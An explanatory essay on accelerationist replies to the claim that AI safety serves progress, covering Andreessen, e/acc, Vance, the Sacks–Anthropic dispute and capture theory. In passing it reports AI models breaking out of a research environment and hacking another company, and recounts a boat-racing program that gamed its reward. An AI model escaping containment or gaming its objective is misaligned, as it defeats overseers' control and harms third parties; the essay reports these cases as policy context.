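# Accelerationist Replies to the Claim That AI Safety Serves Progress

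## What does it mean to say that AI safety enables progress?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, error or a system acting against its developers' intentions. It includes technical research, testing before release, security at the companies that train the models, and laws that require such measures. Many of its advocates argue that it also helps AI progress in the long run, because people use technology they trust and accidents destroy trust, so a careful industry will end up doing more good than a reckless one. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible under few or no AI-specific restrictions, mostly reject this safety-as-enabler argument.

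### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. How widely people use AI, and how much they gain from it, depends on whether they trust it.
2. Serious accidents destroy that trust or provoke harsh rules.
3. Safety measures prevent enough accidents to justify their cost in money and delay.
4. Safety measures therefore raise the long-run pace or benefit of AI progress.

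Hardly anyone disputes the claim about trust in its general form. Public trust was a pillar even of the AI principles that the White House issued during Donald Trump's first term, which The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* counted as a win for opponents of prior approval. The dispute is over what causes distrust. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for feeding the public's negative view of AI with warnings about its risks. Amodei replied that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that companies would have to earn trust back by delivering real benefits such as cures for cancer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* By that reasoning, curing a disease might do more for trust than a safety test. The argument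 that safety enables progress by building trust needs a different claim, which Amodei makes in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that people worry about AI because they correctly perceive that its risks are real. These are all assertions by interested parties, and none comes with evidence that would separate one cause of distrust from another.

There is at least a case that preventing accidents serves progress. In July 2026 models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. The accident therefore delayed development without any legislative action. But OpenAI also attributed its new controls to an unreleased model that posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's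 own framework, and an accelerationist can fairly blame that part of the delay on caution. Precaution can also provoke backlash. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that coercive social distancing and vaccine mandates during Covid produced a political reaction that may last for decades.

The claim about cost lends itself to a little arithmetic. Suppose a safety test delays a model by a time *d* and lowers by Δ*p* the probability of a setback of length *L*. Counting time alone, the test pays for itself when

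Δ*p* × *L* > *d*.

A test that takes one week, set against a two-week pause like OpenAI's, has to cut the chance of that pause by more than half. Set against a ten-year stall, roughly 520 weeks, the same test needs to cut the chance by only about 0.2 percentage points. The argument therefore draws most of its force from the prospect of a very long setback, such as the one that writers on both sides see in the history of nuclear power. The OpenAI pause is a much smaller thing. (The sum leaves out the people whom an accident hurts, and counting them would strengthen the case for the test.)

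### From "useful" to "required"

Nothing in the four lines mentions the law. A company could accept all of them, test its models with great care and still oppose every bill on the subject. Policy needs a further step:

5. The law should therefore require safety measures.

Most accelerationist replies attack this step. It follows from line 4 only if companies left to themselves would do too little, legislators can tell which measures work, the regulated companies will not bend the rules to their own advantage, and the rules will not grow far beyond the point where they are worth having. Someone can think safety research is excellent and still deny any of these conditions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's view that the supposed trade-off between regulation and innovation is a "false choice", but holds that the instinct to legislate more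 often exceeds its justification.

Amodei has publicly taken this step and acknowledged its drawbacks. By his account, Anthropic feared in 2023 and 2024 that early legislation would create pointless paperwork and miss the largest risks. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had also found from its own voluntary safety framework that when the list of requirements is fixed, those that matter little are very likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort. The company therefore backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

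By 2026 Amodei had concluded that the risks had arrived. His essay calls for mandatory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power, modeled on the US aviation regulator, for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. This would be an approval regime, in which a developer may not release a model until an authority or assessor permits it. The essay ends with the enabling claim that the sooner sane policies arrive, the sooner everyone shares in AI's benefits. But Amodei doesn't estimate how long the testing would take or how much backlash it would avert, so the premise that the burden of safety measures is acceptable remains unproved, even though his proposal depends heavily on it.

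Five pieces of legislation come up again and again in the dispute:

- **SB 1047** (California): a bill for safety testing of the costliest models before release, with liability for careless developers; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
- **SB 53** (California, 2025): a transparency law under which large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- **RAISE Act** (New York): a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.
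- **SB 315** (Illinois, 2026): a similar law that adds yearly independent audits from 2028.
- **EU AI Act** (2024): in LawAI's description the first comprehensive legal framework designed for AI, with extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Accelerationists and techno-optimists

Techno-optimists hold that technology is the main source of human welfare. Many are accelerationists, but the two words mean different things, and some of the best-known techno-optimists accept a form of the argument that AI safety enables progress.

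In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, which leaves technology as "the only perpetual source of growth". He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2% of the value they create, while the rest flows to society. If that is right, the public bears most of the loss when someone delays a useful technology, and Andreessen concludes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". The manifesto lists among its enemies the precautionary principle and regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the interest of the regulated industry. The Nordhaus figure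 concerns benefits that spill over to outsiders, but harms can spill over too, which Andreessen does not discuss. A developer who receives a small share of the gain may also bear only a small share of the damage, which is the usual economic case for regulation.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, popularised the word "accelerationism" in Silicon Valley. The movement began online in 2022, and one of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in the newsletter of "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The text argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more free energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive products of this tendency. Its case against regulation borrows a theorem from the geneticist Ronald Fisher. In the text's version, the average fitness of a population rises at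 a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. The text argues that markets keep variance high by trying many things at once. Regulators, it claims, work from crude models of a chaotic system and slow adaptation by suppressing variance to make the system easier to control.

The analogy does not address failures that destroy a whole population, because selection improves a population by letting some variants fail while others survive. The text also has an unusual measure of progress, which is how far we follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilisations, and it professes no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone who holds that view need not care whether safety raises human welfare, so the safety-as-enabler argument, which assumes a shared idea of what progress is for, will not persuade them. Most accelerationists who argue about legislation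 are closer to Andreessen, who insists that the machines work for us.

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes a culture of progress, accepts the argument through line 4 but is wary of line 5. His essay *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, on The Roots of Progress, makes two claims. The first is that safety "is a part of progress", an achievement like wealth or health, and that the people who invented clinical trials advanced medicine. Figures about lost growth can't refute this claim, because it concerns what should count as progress. The second, tactical claim is that people are already worried and will adopt some other plan if nobody offers them one that lets AI development continue. Crawford also concedes a good deal to the opposition. He writes that safety has become an obsession that delayed lifesaving treatments and stopped useful trials,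 and that opponents of new technology attract "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for a coalition in which sincere moral campaigners and people who stand to profit back the same rule. He fears a new agency that would demand proof of safety before approving any AI system.

Buterin's position is harder to classify. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) reported was a response to Andreessen, says he is very uneasy about arguments for slowing technology but insists that direction matters as well as speed. His alternative, d/acc, is to selectively accelerate technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power out, such as air filters that stop a pandemic and more secure software. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, adds that safety is often a public good that markets undersupply, and that giving up a technology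 can itself be progress, as it was with ozone-destroying CFCs.

Buterin's preferred form of regulation is legal liability, because it adapts to harms that nobody foresaw. He did not think SB 1047 threatened open-source AI, but he criticized it for focusing on training cost just as new models were making that a poor guide to capability. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would require industrial AI chips to get new signatures each week from three international bodies to keep running, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Buterin considers himself a techno-optimist, yet this power is far more drastic than anything in SB 53, which suggests that labels in this debate are a weaker guide to people's policy views than one might expect.

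### Precaution and permission

The dispute over AI rests on an older one about who must prove what. Under the precautionary principle, an authority may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. The classic wording, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, is that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

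The rival doctrine is permissionless innovation, and its leading advocate is Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Under it, people may try out new technologies and business models by default, and the law steps in when harm appears. Thierer (2022) argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* that engineers discover most faults by using things and watching them fail, so a rule that forbids use until a product is faultless also stops them from learning how to make it safer. Such a rule can miss real dangers as well as target imaginary ones, since nobody can foresee every harm. Lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law allow engineers to learn from use because they act after the fact.

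This reverses the safety-as-enabler argument. If safety comes from experience, then speed produces safety and delay postpones it. The reasoning works well for faults that are small, frequent and reversible, and Thierer concedes that it does not cover everything. The size of the exception depends on whether a harm must meet every criterion or only one. In 2022 Thierer listed six features of a harm that could justify the strictest controls, including irreversibility and a direct threat to life, and joined them with "or", so read literally, any one is enough. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, the harm must be "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". An AI-assisted pandemic would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that it is highly probable, so it would meet only the first test.

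Thierer's summary of the opposing view is also stronger than the Wingspread sentence, which only allows action under uncertainty. He describes a rule under which innovators must prove that their products will not cause any theoretical harm, a standard no product could meet. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object to this kind of treatment in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, saying that policymakers present precaution as tantamount to luddism. Transparency laws such as SB 53 fit neither description well, since they require developers to report but not to wait for permission. The testing regime that Amodei now proposes is much closer to the rule Thierer describes.

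### Motive, effect and change over time

Replies to the argument that safety enables progress tend to combine separate claims. In the August 2026 exchange, as Kahn recounts it, the investor David Sacks, who had been the Trump administration's AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he was using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks also predicted that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, would create long queues for models and hold the United States back against China. The accusation is about motive and the prediction is about effect, so either could be true without the other. For example, a company could back a rule for cynical reasons and the rule could still serve the public.

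Motive and effect call for different evidence. Lobbying records, private messages and the dates when people first voiced their fears are evidence about motive, while compliance costs, release delays and market shares are evidence about effect. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that many of the laws Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies. This is relevant to the laws' effect, but it doesn't settle the question of his motives or guarantee that a later legislature will keep the exemptions.

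The last worry is about change over time, and it can survive good answers on both other points. Thierer quotes the lawyer Philip K. Howard's remark that law has piled up "like sediment in a harbor", and cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. The figure shows that rules last, but only the history of particular rules can show whether they also spread. That history already includes Anthropic, which supported disclosure laws in 2025, called for a power to block releases in 2026, and expects that still stricter measures may follow. Amodei presents this as a response to mounting evidence of danger, while an accelerationist will see a ratchet, in which restrictions grow easily and are seldom removed. Both accounts predict tighter rules as models become more capable, so the way to tell them apart is to see whether anyone repeals a rule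 when the danger it was meant to prevent fails to appear.

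## What have accelerationists answered?

Accelerationists have seldom tried to rebut point by point the argument that AI safety serves progress. Most of their best-known texts answered something more immediate, such as a burst of frightening headlines or a rival's essay. Over three years, though, their replies came closer to addressing the argument. In 2023 Marc Andreessen argued that the dangers were mostly imaginary. By August 2026 other investors were arguing that talk of danger was damaging the industry.

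### Andreessen's two essays

In June 2023 Andreessen said on a podcast that he had written a 7,000-word essay on AI because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He was answering people who had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. His essay links to news of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wanted AI development shut down.

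Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the alarm about AI a moral panic, by which he means a fear that may start from a legitimate concern but grows until it gets in the way of dealing with serious problems. He sorts the people who want restrictions into Yandle's sincere Baptists and profit-seeking bootleggers. The bootleggers, in his account, are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that startups and open-source developers could not challenge. He suspects some of the apparent Baptists too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them.

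Andreessen's main claim is that the bootleggers end up writing the rules even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks then grew much larger. But Andreessen doesn't estimate how large they would have become without the act, so they may have grown in spite of it. A reader who accepts his point about salaries and discounts the views of paid safety researchers should also discount his, because he is a paid investor whose essay ends with a pledge that his venture capital firm will back as many AI builders as it can.

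Andreessen accepts that questioning motives is not enough, and goes on to five risks. He rejects four of them:

- **Extinction:** AI is not alive, so it has no goals and will no more turn on us than a toaster will. He adds that the fear is unscientific, because nobody says what would disprove it.
- **Harm to society:** attempts to make AI's output "safe" will turn into censorship.
- **Unemployment:** machines make goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things and so creates new jobs.
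- **Inequality:** the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everyone.

He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things. In the version on the website of his firm, a16z, he replies that hacking, terrorism and making biological weapons are already crimes, and that defenders can use AI too. He says a government that wanted to stop AI would have to monitor every computer, since AI is only "math and code". He thinks the greatest risk is that China will win the race to develop AI.

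The essayist Alan Jacobs points out in an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay that Andreessen first promises every child an infinitely compassionate AI tutor and later insists that AI is merely code. Andreessen could answer that a program can act compassionately without feeling anything, but then a program can also act dangerously without wanting anything, so comparing AI to a toaster doesn't show that it is safe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they did not need to be alive to do it. The break-in also exposes a gap in Andreessen's remedy for misuse, because there was no human hacker for criminal law to deter.

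His demand for a testable claim has held up better. He asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone, and in 2023 he thought that those giving warnings mostly had no answer. AI companies have since written down thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI judged in August 2026 that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. People can dispute where a company sets its thresholds, but that dispute is more scientific than the one he complained about.

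Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October 2023 and answered a whole tradition of thought. Andreessen writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names such as existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle. He says the precautionary principle was invented to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and that it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. He is gentler about his opponents than he was in June, now saying that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But on AI he is harsher. He calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI would have prevented them but someone stopped it from existing.

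Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that Andreessen would have made a powerful case about the harm of slowing innovation if he had stopped at the lives AI could save, and that his list of enemies weakened it. The point about lives bears on the argument that safety enables progress, because it implies that people die during each week of delay whom AI could have saved. But it doesn't settle whether safety testing saves more lives than it loses. Anyone who counts the patients a late cure fails to save must also count the people an accident kills, and the patients who miss out on cures if that accident sets the technology back by years. An advocate of safety testing can therefore accept all of Andreessen's moral premises and still conclude that testing saves lives.

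The manifesto also offers market discipline as an alternative to regulation. In its account, sellers who displease their buyers must improve or leave the market, and competition prevents monopolies and cartels from forming. If that holds for AI, companies already have a reason to make their products safe, and a law adds only cost.

### Vance in Paris

JD Vance, the US vice president, took several of these ideas into government. In February 2025 he spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to an international meeting on AI safety. According to Value the Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*, he criticized the Biden administration for being too risk-averse and mocked a speech Kamala Harris had given as vice president at the earlier summit.

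In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) says he has come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argues that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and that building power plants and chip factories will win the AI future, not "hand-wringing about safety". As evidence that regulation burdens small companies, he cites the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He says that small firms must pay endless legal costs or risk huge fines, and that some have blocked European users instead.

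Vance also turns Andreessen's suspicion of bootleggers into advice for governments. He says that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already lead the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he says, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a sensible question, and it would be just as sensible to ask it of a large company that lobbies against a rule. But Vance names no company or rule, and he has already answered the question earlier in the speech by saying that any restriction on AI's development now would unfairly benefit incumbents.

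Vance says that to create trust between America and its partners, the world needs regulation that fosters AI and does not strangle it. The safety-as-enabler argument is instead about whether the people who will use AI or live with its consequences trust it. A treaty between friendly governments wouldn't necessarily make a nervous patient accept an AI's diagnosis. Vance therefore neither addresses nor denies the argument's first premise in the speech.

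The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed his speech as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation in favor of permissionless innovation. That describes most of the speech, but near the end Vance says that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", and he promises to stop hostile governments from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten people. He compares AI to a saber that once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which is dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. Anyone who holds this view accepts that AI is dangerous, which Andreessen largely denied, and disagrees with safety advocates mainly about whose use of it to worry about.

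### Clark's fear and Sacks's charge

The next exchange began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the text of a talk given in Berkeley by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark calls himself a technology optimist because he expects AI to become far more capable soon, but he also says he is "deeply afraid". One reason is that AI tools had begun to write parts of the code for their successors. Another is that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as if it knew it was a tool.

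Clark uses an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, to explain the underlying problem. Researchers there wanted a program to drive a fast lap in a boat-racing video game, but they rewarded it for points. The program learned to score by circling through the same barrel again and again, hitting walls and catching fire on the way, and it never finished the race. Clark adds that his policy views don't depend on whether AI is conscious. The boat is a good reply to Andreessen's toaster comparison, since nobody thinks the program was alive.

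His policy proposals are mild by comparison. He wants AI companies to listen to the public, and he urges people to demand data from them on jobs, users' mental health and models that misbehave. But he predicts there "will surely be some crisis", and says a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things". He wants policy ideas and a system of transparency to be ready before then.

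On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark's essay is weak evidence of regulatory capture. It proposes no license or approval process, and the disclosures it asks for would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals. The remark about air cover helps Sacks more, because it can be read as a plan to use fear to pass laws that voters would otherwise refuse. It can also be read as a warning that frightened politicians make drastic laws, so it is better to pass moderate ones first. On that reading, Clark was himself arguing that safety enables progress, and Sacks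 responded by accusing him of bad motives.

Sacks's other charge, that Anthropic caused the rush of state laws, has some basis. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic had opposed a federal proposal to block state AI regulation for ten years and was the only major AI developer to back SB 53. But backing one state's law doesn't show that Anthropic was principally responsible for a national frenzy. Sacks also argued that, whoever caused the state laws, a "patchwork" of different rules would stifle innovation and could make America lose the race to China, the only other country he thought could win it.

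Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then joined the quarrel, calling Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks answered that the company's real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was trying to sneak in laws for the whole country through one state. Both advisers alleged a hidden purpose, but California passed SB 53 in public. Krishnan had a point about the law's reach, since a law in the state where many AI companies are based can affect how they behave everywhere.

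Amodei responded on October 21 with a statement stressing how much he and the administration agreed on. He endorsed Vance's view that policy should maximize the helpful uses of AI and minimize the harmful ones. He also said that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only after it exempted all but the largest developers, a relevant answer to the claim that the law harms startups. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which reported his remarks on SB 53, puts the law's threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to the technology site The Decoder.

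Nearly everyone in the exchange had money or power at stake, so disqualifying speakers for having an interest in the outcome would exclude almost all of them. Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who posted in support of Sacks, ran a competing AI company. 404 Media wrote that many critics of the industry agree with Sacks that dramatic warnings are self-serving because they make AI companies seem more powerful. But it found the argument less compelling coming from Sacks, because working for the president gave him a better way to influence regulation.

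### The exchange of August 2026

The quarrel resumed in August 2026 on "All-In", a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker took this as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone decide who may use the most powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic". Anthropic's head of communications called the story "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks replied that Amodei had not denied it himself. A secondhand remark that the company denies is weak evidence of Amodei's motives.

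Baker's complaint that Amodei's warnings had soured the public on AI bears directly on the argument that safety enables progress. According to Kahn, this hostility had fed opposition to new data centers, and Baker feared that it would make the United States lose its lead. He wanted Amodei to present AI more positively. Baker therefore accepts that AI needs the public's trust, but he thinks that people who warn about accidents damage it in the way the safety argument expects accidents to. If he is right, a company could help progress by testing its models thoroughly and saying less about its reasons for doing so.

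Amodei blamed a wider crisis of trust and replied on X that "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not end it. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. In Kahn's account, neither man cites polling. Surveys taken before and after a prominent warning, and before and after a prominent accident, would show which changes opinion more. It would also help to know why people object to data centers, since someone worried about an electricity bill may never have heard of Amodei.

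Amodei gave a fuller answer on regulatory capture than he had in 2025. He said that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology and favoring large companies, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple. Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading developers while "advantaging" smaller ones. He conceded that AI naturally concentrates economic power because powerful models need so much computing to train and run. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, only partly solve this because they need computing power too. He still wanted rules that left room for them.

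Exemptions protect a startup while it stays small. They do less for a company about to cross the threshold, or for a group that wants to give away a model as capable as Anthropic's best. Anthropic would have most reason to fear these competitors, and Sacks had named open-source models among the rivals he thought it wanted to eliminate. The value of Amodei's promise to leave room for them depends on the details of the rules.

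Sacks then moved from motives to consequences, with his prediction that a "DMV for AI" would mean long queues and a handicap against China. This is the most testable thing that any of the accelerationists said in the exchange, and a little queueing theory shows what it depends on. Suppose there is one testing office, models arrive at random and the length of a test also varies at random. If an average test takes a time *T* and the office is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average wait before a test begins is

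*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × *T*.

If a testing office is busy half the time, a developer waits, on average, as long as one test takes. If it is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is nineteen times as long, so a one-week test would delay a model by twenty weeks in all. That delay would be justified only if the test cut the chance of a ten-year stall in AI development by nearly 4 percentage points. Without a queue, a cut of about 0.2 points would be enough. Sacks will be right about the queues if the government understaffs the office, but he will probably be wrong if only a handful of companies train models large enough to need testing and the office has spare capacity.

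Delay also has drawbacks that don't depend on China. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the British government began to study how losing access to such models would affect Britain's economy. According to a report that Kahn summarizes, one worry was that even a short delay could leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. This supports Sacks's view that waiting is harmful, although the administration that imposed this delay opposed heavy regulation.

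Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies think it "too powerful to centralize". This differs sharply from Andreessen's claim in 2023 that AI is a computer program like any other. Since both sides agree that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, they argue about who should control it, and Sacks sees a safety test as dangerous partly because someone has to run it.

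Kahn himself replies that many industries thrive under safety rules. He quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that OpenAI and Anthropic face fewer rules than a San Francisco sandwich shop, though he notes that SB 53 has made this less true. Despite its rules, the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier, but argues that the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. He makes the same case for cars, saying regulation is not the main reason for that industry's concentration. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

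These examples show that safety rules and competition can coexist, which refutes the claim that all regulation ends in monopoly. They are less useful against Sacks's prediction about queues. Restaurants do not need an inspector's permission to serve each new dish, and the real DMV licenses drivers but does not decide whether a carmaker may launch a new model. China's labeling rules also do not show that it would hold back a powerful model for testing. A closer comparison would be with an industry whose products need approval one at a time, such as medicines or aviation, which Amodei himself chose as his model.

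### What would count as evidence

Another reply is that small restrictions lead to large ones, a slippery slope that Andreessen called "an inevitability" in a June 2023 essay. In September 2026, critics also called Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown a cartel. The table shows what each reply denies and what would help decide whether it is right.

| Reply | Premise it denies | Evidence for the reply | Evidence against it |
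|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings cause the distrust | Accidents are the main threat to trust | Opinion sours after warnings, with no accident | Opinion sours after accidents, even among people who missed the warnings |
| Delay costs more than it saves | Safety measures justify their cost | Long queues; foreign rivals pull ahead | Quick tests catch faults that would have caused long stoppages |
| Regulatory capture | Companies will not bend the rules to their advantage | Records show a company seeking rules in order to burden rivals | The company backs rules that cost it more than its rivals |
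| Shelter for large companies | Rules leave smaller rivals able to compete | Small developers quit or sell after a rule takes effect | New companies keep entering, and exemptions last |
| Cartel | Developers who slow down together serve the public | Members raise prices or shut out newcomers | Outsiders can check the danger and end the slowdown |
| Moderate front | Advocates want only the measures they propose | Advocates privately describe modest rules as a step toward a ban | Advocates oppose stricter bills when the evidence is weak |
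| The market supplies safety | Companies left alone would do too little | Unregulated developers fix serious risks to outsiders | Developers cut testing when a rival speeds up |
| Precaution keeps growing | Rules stop where they cease to be worthwhile | Rules spread although the feared harm never appears | Legislators narrow or repeal rules that prove unnecessary |

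## What does capture theory predict, and what would prove capture?

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, an idea that economists have argued over for more than fifty years. The theory explains why a company might welcome rules that cost it money, but it is much less useful for showing that a particular rule came about this way. People on both sides of the AI debate draw conclusions from it that don't follow.

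### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and the rules work mainly to its benefit. He was attacking the belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

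Stigler started from the government's power to coerce, which even the richest company lacks. An industry can use that power to obtain a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gain for existing firms. This was how he explained US quotas on imported oil. By his figures, the quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

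Voters put up with this, in Stigler's account, because they have little reason to learn about it. Five billion dollars spread over roughly 200 million Americans is about $25 each, too little to make most people study oil policy, while a refiner's share of the gain would pay for many lobbyists. The same reasoning applies to AI, though not only in the way accelerationists suppose. A rule that kept startups out would cost each customer a little, and nobody would miss the products that never appeared. But the benefits of safety are also spread across many people. If a test slightly lowers everyone's risk of dying in a pandemic and costs five companies a great deal, Stigler's theory predicts that the companies will fight the test and often win.

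He tested the theory on the weight limits US states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, but 14,000 if it served only one, because it then did not compete with the railroad.

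In that case, the industry that gained was a rival of the regulated one, and the same could happen with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that schools, hospitals, lawyers, banks and media companies could all try to sway such an agency because AI threatens their business. It adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory moats, or lasting barriers against competitors, in recent decades. If that is right, strict AI rules may most benefit businesses and professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers who want to protect their fees.

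Stigler's evidence was thin. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile. Heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. The theory also fit poorly with events in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the US government imposed environmental and consumer rules that industries had fought and opened airlines and trucking to competition.

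ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's own Stigler Center, concedes that capture theory has trouble explaining how regulation begins, because industries often oppose new rules. Nearly all AI safety law is new, so the theory is a poor guide to whether Anthropic brought about SB 53. It is more useful for predicting what might happen to a testing office after ten years of daily contact with the companies it tests.

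### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Stigler said little about people who campaign for a rule because they believe in it. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) included them in its account of regulation. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed federal rules, hoping to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, many regulators already knew it, and some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

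Yandle's example is the laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) describes the two groups' roles more clearly. The Baptists supply a moral reason that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers, who are "simply in it for the money", spend some of their expected profit on politics. Yandle thinks that neither group can succeed alone. But the theory doesn't require them to meet, conspire or lie, and the Baptists may be both sincere and right about drinking.

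Yandle's later essay adds that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want the legal bars closed, but they would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, which would ruin them. The details can therefore reveal their influence. Yandle's clues include stricter terms for newcomers, exemptions for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of setting a target. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments required scrubbers, devices that clean smoke, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned cleaner coal. This delighted producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups. Western mines lost much of the advantage of their cleaner coal.

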